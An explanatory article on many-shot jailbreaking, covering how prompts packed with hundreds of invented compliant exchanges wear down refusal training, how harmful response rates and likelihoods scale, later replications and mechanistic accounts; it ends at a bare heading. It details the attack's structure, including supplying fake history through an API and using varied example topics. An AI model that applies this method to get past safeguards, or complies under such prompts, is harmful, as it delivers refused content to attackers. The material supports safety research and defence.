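# Many-shot jailbreaking: how harmful compliance scales with the number of examples in the prompt

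## What many-shot jailbreaking is and how its success is measured

Many-shot jailbreaking is a method of getting a large language model to answer requests that its developers trained it to refuse. The attacker fills a prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with such requests, and puts the real request at the end. The model normally still refuses after a handful of these exchanges, but leading models of 2023 often complied after a few hundred. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described the effect in April 2024 and found that it grows in a regular way with the number of exchanges.

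### Context windows, in-context learning and refusal training

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software then picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can process at once. The developer's instructions, the conversation so far, any documents the user has pasted in, and the answer being generated must all fit within this limit. Anything else the model can draw on comes from its weights, the numerical parameters set during training.

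Examples in a prompt can be enough to change a model's behaviour. If a prompt lists ten English words, each followed by its Welsh translation, and then an eleventh English word alone, a capable model will usually continue with the Welsh, even though the prompt contains no instruction to translate and the model's weights don't change. Researchers call this in-context learning and call each example a shot. A zero-shot prompt contains only the question, a few-shot prompt has a handful of examples before it, and a many-shot prompt has dozens or hundreds.

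Refusal training, by contrast, changes the weights. Developers start with a model trained to predict text in general. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it further on sample conversations that contain the answers they want, including refusals of harmful requests. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a second model trained on human preferences scores them, and the training procedure shifts the weights towards answers that score well. The finished model will decline a plain harmful request, such as one for help with fraud.

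Many-shot jailbreaking uses in-context learning to counteract refusal training. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a post for a general audience, describes the attack as a special case of in-context learning in which the examples demonstrate compliance with harmful requests.

### The prompt in outline, and who can send it

The prompt is a transcript in which a user makes a series of different harmful requests and an assistant complies with each one, for as many exchanges as the context window allows. The conversation is invented, and the model under attack wrote none of the assistant's lines. The transcript ends with the request that the attacker actually wants answered. In its basic form, the prompt relies only on the examples and contains no argument for compliance or order to ignore the rules.

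The prompts in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024), the paper that named the attack, contained up to 256 exchanges. The longest prompts of policy-breaking requests came to nearly 70,000 tokens, or roughly 300 tokens per exchange, which is a couple of paragraphs.

The basic attack also needs an interface that accepts an invented history. Consumer chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not let users write the assistant's earlier replies, so Anil and colleagues noted that the plain version requires access to an API, the interface developers use to build software on a model. APIs accept supplied history for ordinary reasons. Many keep no record between calls, so the developer's software has to resend the whole conversation each time, and developers sometimes want to show the model an example of a good reply. Anthropic still tells developers in its current documentation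 that earlier assistant turns need not have come from Claude. An attacker can therefore still supply an invented history today, though this does not show whether the attack succeeds against current models.

### From a few examples to hundreds

The idea predates the name "many-shot jailbreaking". In 2023, Rao and colleagues proposed a version with a few examples, called "few-shot hacking", and Wei, Wang and Wang studied a similar "in-context attack". Both used short prompts and had little alternative, since a typical context window at the start of 2023 held about 4,000 tokens, enough for perhaps a dozen exchanges of the length that Anil and colleagues later used.

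Context windows then grew from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million over the course of 2023, according to Anil and colleagues. Google researchers had reported the upper figure for Gemini 1.5. Anthropic gave a lower maximum, a million tokens or more, for the models people could use at the time. A million is now an ordinary size. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists it for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, among others. A window of that size would hold around 3,000 exchanges, more than ten times as many as anyone put into a prompt in the 2024 experiments.

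Anthropic released the paper on 2 April 2024, and a revised version appeared later that year in the main conference track of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Before publishing, the researchers met with many other providers of language models to disclose the findings and the defences they had tried. Anthropic said it had already put some defences in place on its own systems.

Anthropic gave several reasons for publishing an attack that others could copy. The attack was simple and a shorter version was already public, so other people would probably discover it soon if they had not already. Wider knowledge of it might speed up a fix, and the company wanted developers to get used to sharing such weaknesses with each other. It also argued that early 2024 was a good time to learn about the attack, because models could not yet cause truly catastrophic harm but later ones might. Anil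 and colleagues acknowledged that malicious users could easily adopt the method, but judged that the benefits of disclosure outweighed this risk. Anthropic's argument about model capabilities would be harder to make for a comparable discovery in 2026.

### What the researchers tested

Anil and colleagues built their experiments on three collections of questions, which differ in what counts as a bad answer.

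The first collection consists of requests that break the large providers' usage policies. It has about 10,000 questions, some 2,500 in each of four categories. The researchers report results under violent or hateful content, deception, discrimination, and illegal or regulated goods. They read 200 questions from each category to check that a direct answer would be harmful. This collection is the closest of the three to what people usually mean by a jailbreak.

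The second, which Perez and colleagues published in 2022, consists of yes/no questions that probe for malign personality traits, mainly psychopathy but also narcissism, Machiavellianism, the belief that ends justify means, and a drive to acquire resources. A bad answer is a single word that expresses the trait, so it gives nobody dangerous information. The measurement is very clean because there are only two possible answers.

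The third collection has 568 harmless questions, on subjects such as cookery and music, that people had written for an earlier project. In the examples, an assistant insults the person who asked, and the test is whether the model does the same. Because the questions are harmless, a model cannot avoid the bad behaviour by recognising a dangerous topic.

In most experiments the final question came from the same collection as the examples before it, which favours the attacker. A prompt full of insults, for instance, ended with a question that invited another insult. When the examples came from other topics, the attack could still work, but only if those examples were varied enough.

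The experiments covered five models from 2023: Claude 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and Mistral 7B. The comparison across all five used only the personality questions, and most of the other experiments ran on Claude 2.0 alone. Llama 2's context window of 4,096 tokens limited the number of examples it could take. Later studies tested newer models. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) evaluates models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, though its prompts average only about 2,600 to 5,300 tokens on those four.

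### The harmful response rate

One way to measure success is the harmful response rate, which is the share of answers that are harmful when the prompt is sent many times with different questions. It is easy to understand and corresponds to what an attacker would experience.

Anil and colleagues used Claude 2.0 itself, in a separate role, to judge the answers to policy-breaking requests. They gave it around 12 hand-labelled examples and had it sort answers into refusals and potentially harmful responses. Its classifications matched human labels on about 98% of 2,000 further answers. For the insults, they instead asked Claude 2.0 whether each reply was rude, yes or no, and did not report how accurate those judgements were.

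A classifier that is right 98% of the time is good enough to tell a rate of 5% from one of 50%, but it is of little use near zero, where its mistakes may be as common as harmful answers. Sample size is another limit. The published rates for the policy-breaking requests are all multiples of 1/256, so the smallest possible rate above zero is 0.39%, or one harmful answer. (The stated sample was 512 questions per category, but the figures look as if they come from half that.) With four examples in the prompt, the rate was either zero or 0.39% in every category, so these results can't show whether the fourth example made any difference.

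Part of the team repeated the test on HarmBench, a public benchmark for jailbreaks, with separately written code and a different judge. They used 200 harmful behaviours from the benchmark and had GPT-4 classify the answers. GPT-4's classifications matched HarmBench's own labels on 91% of about 200,000 existing samples. Claude 2.0 gave a harmful response in 31% of cases when the prompt contained 128 examples. This makes it less likely that the original result depended on one question set or one classifier, although the second test was run by colleagues of those who ran the first.

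### The negative log-likelihood of a harmful answer

The second measure does without sampling. The researchers take a harmful answer that they already have, place it after the prompt, and read off the probability that the model gives to it. The negative log-likelihood, or NLL, is minus the logarithm of that probability. In symbols, for a prompt of *n* question-and-answer pairs (q₁, a₁) to (qₙ, aₙ), a final question q\* and a harmful answer a\*:

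NLL = average of −log P(a\* | q₁, a₁, …, qₙ, aₙ, q\*)

The average covers many choices of examples and final questions. A lower NLL means the harmful answer is more likely, and an NLL of zero would mean it is certain.

An invented case shows what this adds. Take a question with a one-word harmful answer, and suppose that more and more examples raise the probability of that word as follows (logarithms are natural):

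| Probability of the harmful answer | NLL | Harmful answers expected in 256 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.0003 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.03 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.7 | 128 |

The harmful answer is a hundred times more likely in the second row than in the first, but an experimenter who counts answers would almost certainly see no harmful ones in either case and would report a rate of zero both times. The NLL falls by 4.6 between these rows, and by the same amount in the next hundredfold step, where harmful answers begin to appear in the sample. Anil and colleagues chose the NLL for their scaling analysis because a model can become much more likely to comply while its measured harmful response rate stays at zero.

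The measure also takes little compute. A language model gives a probability to every token based on the tokens before it, so one pass over a prompt with 100 exchanges produces 100 measurements. The first answer counts as a case with no examples, the second as a case with one, and so on. The measure only works if the provider reveals these probabilities. Google DeepMind's models did not support this, so the researchers left them out.

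For the yes/no questions, the NLL converts directly into a probability, so an NLL of 0.1 means that the model gives the bad answer a probability of about 90%. The NLLs of longer answers are harder to interpret. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the NLLs of the tokens add up. If a model gave each token of a 200-token answer a probability of one in five, the total NLL would be about 320, which corresponds to a probability with about 140 zeros after the decimal point. In the experiments on policy-breaking requests, the NLLs run into the hundreds even at prompt lengths where Claude 2.0 was complying with a fair share of requests. This is possible because a model may be quite likely to give some harmful answer but extremely unlikely to produce one particular wording.

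The probability of a given harmful answer has two factors, the chance that the model complies at all and the chance that, when it complies, it uses exactly those words. The NLL is therefore a sum:

NLL = −log P(complies) − log P(these words, given that it complies)

Examples in the prompt can lower either term. They may make the model more likely to comply, and they also show the usual length, tone and layout of the answers, which makes the wording easier to predict. On long answers, the second effect can hide the first. Raising the chance of compliance from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2 lowers the total by 8.5, while raising the probability of each of 200 tokens by 5% lowers it by nearly 10. A falling NLL on the policy-breaking or insulting answers is therefore weaker evidence that the model is becoming more likely to comply than the same fall on a one-word answer, unless the harmful response rate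 also rises.

Anil and colleagues fitted their power law, NLL = C·n^(−α) + K for a prompt of *n* examples, to the NLL and not to the harmful response rate. They gave no error bars for either measure, explaining that they were interested in trends and preferred to use their compute on more datasets. Outsiders cannot rerun the experiments exactly because the code, the data and several of the models are proprietary.

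## How the likelihood of a harmful answer changes with the number of examples

The NLL of a harmful answer falls in a regular way as the number of examples in the prompt grows. Anil and colleagues found that one formula, a power law, described the fall on the policy-breaking requests, the personality questions and the insults alike:

NLL = C·n^(−α) + K

Here *n* is the number of examples, or shots. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimate from the measurements. Their values differ between models and between sets of questions.

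The intercept, *C*, sets the height of the curve. If *K* is zero, *C* is the NLL with one example in the prompt, so a higher intercept means the harmful answer is less likely to begin with.

The exponent, *α*, sets how fast the curve falls. Each doubling of *n* multiplies the part of the NLL above the floor by 2^(−α), which is 0.71 when α is 0.5 and 0.5 when α is 1. Going from one example to two has the same proportional effect as going from 100 to 200, so each added example lowers the NLL by less than the one before it.

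The floor, *K*, is the NLL that would remain after infinitely many examples. A floor of 0.3 would cap the probability of a one-word answer at about 74%, while a floor of zero would let it approach 100%.

If the floor *K* is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives log NLL = log C − α·log n. The power law is then a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, and α is the steepness of the line. A positive floor makes the curve level off as *n* increases. In the 2024 experiments, the curves for all five models became straight once the prompt held enough examples, and learning from harmless examples gave curves of the same kind.

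### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a harmful answer is one word long, that C = 2, α = 0.5 and K = 0, and that an attacker wants an NLL of 0.25, which corresponds to a probability of about 78%. Rearranging the formula gives the number of examples needed to reach a threshold *T*:

n = (C / (T − K))^(1/α)

With these values, n is (2 / 0.25)², or 64. Changing one constant at a time gives very different results:

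| Constants | Calculation | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| C = 2, α = 0.5, K = 0 | 8² | 64 |
| C doubled to 4 | 16² | 256 |
| α halved to 0.25 | 8⁴ | 4,096 |
| K raised to 0.3 | the NLL never falls below 0.3 | no number is enough |

Doubling the intercept raises the number of examples the attack needs from 64 to 256, and halving the exponent raises it from 64 to 4,096. At 300 tokens per example, 256 examples would take up about 77,000 tokens, which fits easily in a current context window. The 4,096 examples would take up about 1.2 million tokens, too many for a one-million-token window.

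Under the formula, longer context windows also erode the protection that a high intercept gives. Windows of a million tokens hold 250 times as many examples as the 4,000-token windows of early 2023. To offset that growth, a developer would have to raise C about 16-fold if α is 0.5, or about fourfold if α is 0.25.

### Why the harmful response rate does not follow the power law

The harmful response rate rises once the number of examples passes a certain point, as Anil and colleagues write in their post for general readers. The post also describes the attack's effectiveness as following a power law, although the graph beside those words plots the NLL. This wording encouraged the common but less accurate summary that harmful compliance rises as a power law.

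The difference comes from the logarithm in the NLL. The probability of a one-word answer is e^(−NLL), so if the NLL follows a power law without a floor, the probability is e^(−C·n^(−α)). The table below uses invented values again, this time with a much higher intercept (C = 20, α = 0.5, K = 0) to represent a model that strongly resists giving the answer:

| Examples | NLL | Probability of the harmful answer |
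|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.0000002% |
| 4 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 16 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 64 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 256 | 1.25 | 29% |
| 1,024 | 0.63 | 54% |

Throughout the table, each fourfold increase in the number of examples halves the NLL. The probability of a harmful answer looks like zero in the first few rows and then climbs. Small samples miss the early part of this rise, so the number of examples at which the attack seems to start working depends on how many answers the experimenter samples. This apparent threshold does not require a sudden change inside the model.

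### The measured rates

The rates that Anil and colleagues measured on Claude 2.0 have this shape. Their figures for the policy-breaking requests, rounded to one decimal place, are:

| Examples | Violent or hateful content | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
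| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

If the rate itself followed a power law, each doubling of the number of examples would multiply it by the same factor. In the deception category, the factor fell from 5.0 between 8 and 16 examples to 3.1 between 16 and 32, 2.0 between 32 and 64, and 1.4 between 64 and 128. Growth in the other categories also slowed at the larger numbers of examples, as it must when a percentage approaches 100.

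Differences of a few points in this table mean little. If each figure is based on 256 answers, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about plus or minus six percentage points. The rise in the discrimination category from 64.5% to 67.6% could be the start of a plateau or a chance result, and Anil and colleagues reported no plateau on these requests. But they used the same final questions at every prompt length, so comparisons down a column are more reliable than the margin suggests.

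The other two collections took fewer examples to produce harmful answers. Claude 2.0 insulted the user in more than half of its answers after about eight examples, and in more than 90% after 256. On the personality questions, all five models gave the bad answer about psychopathy close to 100% of the time with more than 128 examples, and Claude 2.0 did the same on the other four traits. These behaviours are easier to copy than an answer to a policy-breaking request, because an insult needs no particular knowledge and the personality questions need only a yes or a no.

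These results only partly support the paper's best-known claim, that the attack fails completely with five examples but "works consistently with 256 shots". "Consistently" is fair for the insults and the personality questions, but not for the policy-breaking requests, where the published figures stop at 205 examples and between 27% and 61% of attempts at that length still failed. Success rates were still rising in most categories and would probably have been higher at 256, but nothing in the table suggests that they would have been close to 100%. Five examples did achieve almost nothing on the policy-breaking requests, but they probably had some effect on the insults, since the model insulted more than half of its users after eight.

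However, an attacker may not need the attack to work consistently. A 39% success rate is still a serious failure for a safeguard, especially if the attacker can try again.

### Effects of format and topic

In one test, Anil and colleagues changed the labels that mark the two speakers in the transcript and measured the NLL of insulting answers. The intercept shifted substantially, but the slope hardly changed. In the formula, this multiplies the number of examples needed to reach a given NLL by a fixed factor. Blocking the usual format would therefore not stop the NLL from falling as examples were added. In this test, the altered formats even seemed to make the attack slightly more effective.

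The topic of the examples made a larger difference. The attack failed when the final request concerned deception and all the examples came from the discrimination category. When the examples instead came from every category except deception, it worked about as well as with examples of deception. The researchers repeated the second test with each of the other categories as the target. In most cases the attack was less effective, but the harmful response rate still rose with the number of examples.

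One interpretation is that a narrow set of examples only shows an assistant complying with one kind of request, while a varied set suggests an assistant that complies with anything. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026), a theoretical treatment of the same effect in models that process images as well as text, treats each harmful example as evidence that the model should behave harmfully. In this account, examples from the same category partly repeat each other, so a set of a given size provides more evidence when it covers more categories.

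Varied examples may not always work better, though. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared single-topic and mixed examples on several open-weight models and found no consistent advantage for the mixed set. Their result might differ from that of Anil and colleagues because the two teams took their examples from different sources. The teams also asked slightly different questions. Anil and colleagues showed that variety matters when the examples leave out the topic of the final request, which doesn't establish that it helps in general.

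### How well the formula fits

The personality questions provide the best evidence for the power law. Their answers are one word long, so wording doesn't affect them, and the plotted values range from around 10 to below 0.01. A curve that stays straight over such a wide range is hard to explain by coincidence.

The evidence from the policy-breaking requests is much weaker. From one example to about 64, the NLL values for all four categories lie between roughly 560 and 400. If there is no floor, this implies an exponent of at most about 0.08, so doubling the number of examples lowers the NLL by only about 5%. Many other formulas would fit a decline this shallow. For example, a logarithmic curve, which falls by an equal amount at each doubling instead of an equal percentage, would stay within about 1% of a power law if both fell from 560 to 400 over this range. Without error bars, a reader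 can't tell which fits better.

The choice between a power law and a logarithmic curve matters more for longer prompts. At 3,000 examples, about as many as a million-token window can hold, the power law in this illustration predicts an NLL of about 293 and the logarithmic curve predicts about 252. These values don't measure how often the model would comply, but the gap between them shows how quickly the forecasts diverge beyond the measured range. Anil and colleagues suggested using power laws to predict how long a prompt an attack would need. Such a prediction is reasonable just beyond the data but is a guess at ten times the length.

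The researchers' method of building prompts also makes the curves look smoother than independent measurements would. They shuffled the question-and-answer pairs and took overlapping stretches of the list, each starting one pair later than the last, so the measurements at different lengths share most of their material. This is a sensible way to reduce noise when comparing lengths, and with enough data it gives the right average, but the smoothness of the resulting curve is not itself evidence that the formula is right.

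The floor, *K*, is also hard to interpret for long answers. No number of examples will make the exact wording of an unseen answer fully predictable, so the curve must level off above zero even if the model complies every time. A positive *K* on a one-word answer would mean that some resistance survives however long the prompt, but on a 200-token answer it may only reflect the many ways the answer could be worded.

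### The bounded power law

The simple formula also fails for prompts with very few examples. As *n* approaches zero, n^(−α) grows without limit, so the formula implies that a model with no examples in its prompt would never give the harmful answer, whereas real models always give it some probability. Anil and colleagues say the intercept measures how likely the harmful answer is with no examples, but the formula is undefined at *n* = 0.

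In an appendix, they propose a modified version that solves the problem, which they call a bounded power law:

NLL = C·(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K

The new constant, *n_c*, marks roughly where the curve starts to bend. With no examples, the NLL is C + K. The curve is nearly flat while *n* is much smaller than *n_c*, and once *n* is much larger, it falls like an ordinary power law with the same exponent. For instance, with α = 0.5 and K = 0, the NLL falls by 29% between the first example and the second under the simple formula, but by only 4% under the bounded version with n_c = 10.

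The researchers tried this version on the psychopathy questions, using models of several sizes from a family older than Claude 2.0. It fitted well even for small numbers of examples. They acknowledged that the good fit might be due only to the extra constant, since a formula with four adjustable constants can fit almost any smooth curve more closely than one with three.

The modification barely affects the main finding, because the two formulas give the same kind of prediction for long prompts. It does change how to interpret the start of the curve. If the bounded version is right, the first few examples have little effect on the model, and the low harmful response rates at four or eight examples are not just a limit of sampling.

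*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* tracked the internal activations of two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, as they processed the same harmful request after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 examples. The activations moved steadily from the region typical of harmful requests towards the region typical of harmless ones, and by 16 examples they lay entirely on the harmless side. In these models, at least, the effect seems to build up from the first few examples, without a long flat stretch.

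### Replications

Other members of the original team ran the closest thing to a replication on Claude 2.0, using the HarmBench benchmark. With 128 examples, the many-shot attack succeeded in 31% of cases. The best earlier attack on that benchmark, an automated method called PAIR, succeeded in 2% of cases against the same model. The many-shot success rate again rose with the number of examples. Drawing the examples from the same category as the final request also raised the success rate, mainly when there were few examples.

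The 31% is lower than the average of 46% across the four categories of policy-breaking requests at the same length, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the questions and judges were different. GPT-4, which judged the HarmBench answers, had a stricter standard for calling an answer harmful than the benchmark's own labels. When the two disagreed, the benchmark's label was "harmful" 77% of the time. The researchers also warned that their prompts contained few examples from some categories, which may have made the attack look weaker than it was.

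The choice of judge can matter far more than this. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, scored eight other attacks on three open-weight models in several ways. One attack had an average success rate of 96.0% when they searched the answers for keywords and 2.7% when a language model assessed the answers. Anil and colleagues had checked both of their judges against existing labels, so an error that large is unlikely in their results. But a difference of 15 percentage points between two studies with different judges could easily be due to the judges alone.

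Later work has reproduced the general pattern on other models. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) found a power law on Llama 3.1 8B with up to 48 examples, although Panickssery also worked on the original study.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) provide a more independent check in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They used personality questions from the same public collection, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B but also on Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The probability of the bad answer changed slowly at first, rose quickly around the 50% mark and then levelled off, all within 128 examples. This S-shaped curve is expected if the NLL falls smoothly. The researchers chose questions on which they expected 128 examples to be enough, so the result provides little evidence about requests that models resist more strongly.

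Bigelow and colleagues also fitted a different formula, in which the logarithm of the odds of the bad answer grows in proportion to a power of *n*. Under this formula, the NLL falls faster than any power law once the model is nearly certain to give the bad answer. Both formulas predict that the model eventually complies almost every time. They differ mostly in how quickly the remaining probability of not complying shrinks, so the S-shape is better established than the exact equation.

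Kim and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with the original study. They measured success rates on Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, using 50 clearly harmful requests and five random orderings of the examples. When the prompt also contained an instruction that encouraged harmful behaviour, the success rate peaked at around 500 to 1,000 tokens, declined, then rose again near the maximum length. With a harmless instruction, the success rate stayed mostly low until a rise at longer lengths, which is closer to the result for Claude 2.0.

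They also separated the effect of the number of examples from that of prompt length, which rose together in the original experiments. They filled 128,000-token prompts with 128, 512 or 2,048 examples and found that the success rate depended mainly on the length of the prompt and much less on the number of examples. If this is true in general, *n* in the power law is partly a proxy for the number of tokens, and the curve combines the effect of learning from examples with a weakening of refusals in long contexts.

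This is a serious challenge to the original result, but it does not overturn it. Kim and colleagues included one of their harmful instructions in the prompt for the comparison, so they did not test the basic attack, which relies on examples alone. They also measured success rates rather than the NLL that the power law describes. Prompt length cannot explain why examples of discrimination failed to produce deceptive answers from Claude 2.0 while varied examples succeeded. Settling the question would require measuring NLL for the basic attack while varying the number of examples and the prompt length separately.

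These later studies measured the curve only for models from 2024. The curves for frontier models from 2026 could have a different height or slope.

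## Why the curve has this shape

Anil and colleagues proposed that a model learns to comply with harmful requests from examples in its prompt in the same way that it learns translation or arithmetic, and that harmful compliance follows a power law in the number of examples because in-context learning generally does. If they are right, a defence that stops a model from learning harmful behaviour from examples may also stop it from learning useful things from them.

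### Power laws on harmless tasks

The team tested the idea on six public question sets unrelated to safety. LogiQA contains logic problems, TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, and Winogrande tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. TriviaQA covers general knowledge, CommonsenseQA covers everyday reasoning, and CREAK consists of true or false claims about people and things. On all six, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the target answer fell roughly as a power law as the researchers added solved questions to the prompt.

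These tests used the base model from which Anthropic made Claude 2.0, before any fine-tuning. The same kind of curve therefore appears even in a model with no refusal training for the examples to weaken.

A shared curve is still weak evidence for a shared mechanism, because many different processes produce power laws. Anil and colleagues cite Xiong and colleagues (2023), who found that a model's loss on general text falls as a power law in the number of preceding tokens. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) fits the same kind of curve to small models trained on Wikipedia articles. These texts don't demonstrate a task, but as they get longer, they give the model more context for predicting the next token. Part of the fall in the NLL of a long harmful answer may have the same source.

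Anil and colleagues claim only "some evidence" that the mechanisms are related. They give no exponents for the six harmless sets, so readers can't check whether the harmless and harmful curves share anything beyond being roughly straight.

An intervention would be a stronger test. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have located attention heads, small components that copy information between tokens, whose removal makes in-context learning collapse. If removing those heads also stopped the many-shot attack, that would be much better evidence for a shared mechanism.

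### A toy model of attention

Anil and colleagues also worked out whether a simplified transformer, the type of network behind these language models, would produce a power law by itself. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, called its activations, and updates them in a series of layers. An attention head updates a token's activations by adding information from earlier tokens, dividing a fixed amount of attention among them.

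The toy model has three steps. Take a prompt that pairs objects with their colours, such as banana with yellow and grass with green, and ends with the word "sky":

1. The early layers gather the information in each example onto its last token, which here is the colour word.
2. In a middle layer, one attention head gives equal attention to all of those last tokens and writes the average of their summaries to the end of the final question.
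3. The remaining layers combine that average with the final question to produce an answer. Nothing else from the examples reaches them.

If vᵢ is the summary of example *i*, the head's output is h = (v₁ + … + vₙ)/n. As the number of randomly chosen examples grows, h approaches v, the average over all possible examples. The typical distance between h and v shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as it does for any average of random samples.

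The NLL approaches its limit faster than that, because errors in opposite directions cancel. To see why, suppose that each summary is a single number with variance σ², and write the NLL as a smooth function f(h). Near v,

f(h) ≈ f(v) + f′(v)·(h − v) + ½·f″(v)·(h − v)²

Now average over many random prompts. The error h − v averages zero, so the middle term disappears. The squared error averages σ²/n, which leaves

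average NLL ≈ f(v) + f″(v)·σ²/(2n)

This is a power law with floor f(v) and exponent α = 1. Anil and colleagues did the calculation for the probability of success and for summaries made of many numbers, but the exponent is the same as long as the probability does not approach zero.

An invented case shows the cancellation. Let f(h) = h², and let each summary be 0 or 2 with equal chance, so v and the limit are both 1. With four examples, the typical error in h is 0.5, but the average of f is 1.25, only 0.25 above the limit. With 100 examples, the typical error is 0.1 and the average of f is 1.01.

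Another source of a 1/n term in the toy model is the special start token at the beginning of every prompt, which also takes some of the head's attention. If the start token gets *w* times as much attention as one example, its share is w/(n + w). For w = 1, that share is 1/2 with one example, 1/10 with nine and 1/100 with 99. The start token pulls the output in the same direction in every prompt, so its effect does not cancel.

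The start token's share can also be written as (1 + n/w)^(−1). This is the bounded power law that Anil and colleagues fitted to the psychopathy questions, with n_c equal to w and the exponent fixed at 1. A start token that receives a lot of attention would therefore explain why the first few examples have little effect.

### The predicted exponent and the measured slopes

The toy model predicts an exponent of 1 for every model and every task, but the measured slopes vary widely. On the policy-breaking requests, the slope is about 0.08 if the curve has no floor. On the personality questions, the NLL drops below 0.01 within a few hundred examples. A curve that fell to 0.01 over 256 examples would have an average slope of about 0.8 if it started at 1, and about 1.25 if it started at 10.

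A shallow slope does not refute the prediction, though. As the textbook treatment in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, the slope on a log-log graph equals the exponent only after subtracting the floor, and the floor for long answers is probably high. The table compares three curves that all fall from 560 to 400 between one example and 64, roughly the range of the policy-breaking requests:

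| Examples | No floor, α = 0.08 | Floor of 397, α = 1 | Floor of 377, α = 1, start token with w = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 560 | 560 | 560 |
| 4 | 501 | 438 | 514 |
| 16 | 447 | 408 | 446 |
| 64 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 1,024 | 320 | 398 | 379 |

Averaging alone (the third column) predicts that most of the fall happens within the first few examples, but the published curves decline steadily. With the start token included, the toy model stays within 3% of the shallow power law up to 64 examples. The two would differ clearly only in longer prompts.

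An exponent of 1 therefore fits the published data on the policy-breaking requests only when the floor and *w* are chosen to make it fit, so the data neither support it nor rule it out. The personality questions are a better test because their floor is close to zero. A slope that stayed well above 1 on those questions, or differed consistently between models, would be evidence against the toy model. Anil and colleagues did report that the exponent varies with model size. They left testing the toy model's two mechanisms to future work.

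### How real models combine examples

Studies of real models support parts of the toy model. For the toy model's first step, *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) summarises earlier work which found that information about each example collects at the label word in the shallow layers, and that the language model later uses it to make its prediction.

Wang and colleagues tested the averaging step, mainly on Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model. They let the end of the prompt attend to only one example at a time and recorded the resulting summary for each example. A weighted sum of these summaries came close to the summary the model formed from the whole prompt, accounting for at least 87.5% of its variance on average. When they inserted the sum into a prompt with no examples, it recovered most of the effect of the original.

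Later examples tended to get more attention than earlier ones, though the imbalance was mild on ordinary tasks. When two-thirds of the examples fitted more than one possible rule, attention shifted towards the examples that settled which rule applied. The model also interpreted each example in light of those before it. The toy model assumes that the summaries are independent and count equally. If that assumption is wrong, the effective number of examples is smaller than *n* and may grow more slowly.

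In-context learning may also strengthen a signal, not only average out noise. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) studied how Gemma 2 2B completes simple three-token patterns. With one example in the prompt, the model was right 17% of the time. When the researchers copied the activations of certain attention heads from a ten-example prompt into the one-example prompt, accuracy rose to 88%. Copying activations from a ten-example prompt into a prompt with no examples raised accuracy from 1% to 56%. The components needed for the task were already in the weights, and the examples made them more active. This looks more like the toy model's shrinking start-token share than its shrinking error, although the study did not test that interpretation.

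*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) found that adding examples to a prompt shifted a model's activations in a consistent direction, almost at right angles to the directions that represented the content of the task. Probes (simple classifiers that read information out of activations) trained on prompts with examples failed on prompts without them. The model seems to have stored the same information in a different form when the prompt included examples.

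These experiments cover only the beginning of the curve. Wang and colleagues mostly used three to ten examples, with a preliminary check at 20, and the pattern-completion study compared prompts with up to ten. With so few examples, the attack had barely started to work on policy-breaking requests.

### How a model learns who is speaking

Anil and colleagues examined a model's activations to explain why changing the speaker labels did not stop the attack. They calculated the average difference between the activations at the user's label and at the assistant's label across 1,000 ordinary conversations. This gave them a direction in activation space that separates the two roles.

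They then replaced the labels in other conversations with unrelated words, such as the names of two fruits, and measured how well the activations at those words aligned with this direction. They averaged the results over 100 conversations, using layer 27 of a 60-layer model. The new labels were poorly aligned with their roles at first, but within a few turns the model represented each word much like the real label it had replaced. With the real labels, the alignment hardly changed over the conversation.

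The model also adapted when the conversation opened with an assistant message, which is unusual in training data. In one such conversation, it represented the two labels the wrong way round at first, but correctly later on.

This is direct evidence that the model learns the format of a conversation from context, and it fits the finding that new labels barely changed the slope of the NLL curve. It does less to explain why compliance increases, because the model learned the roles within a few turns but needed dozens of examples before it often complied with policy-breaking requests.

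### Averaging over many questions

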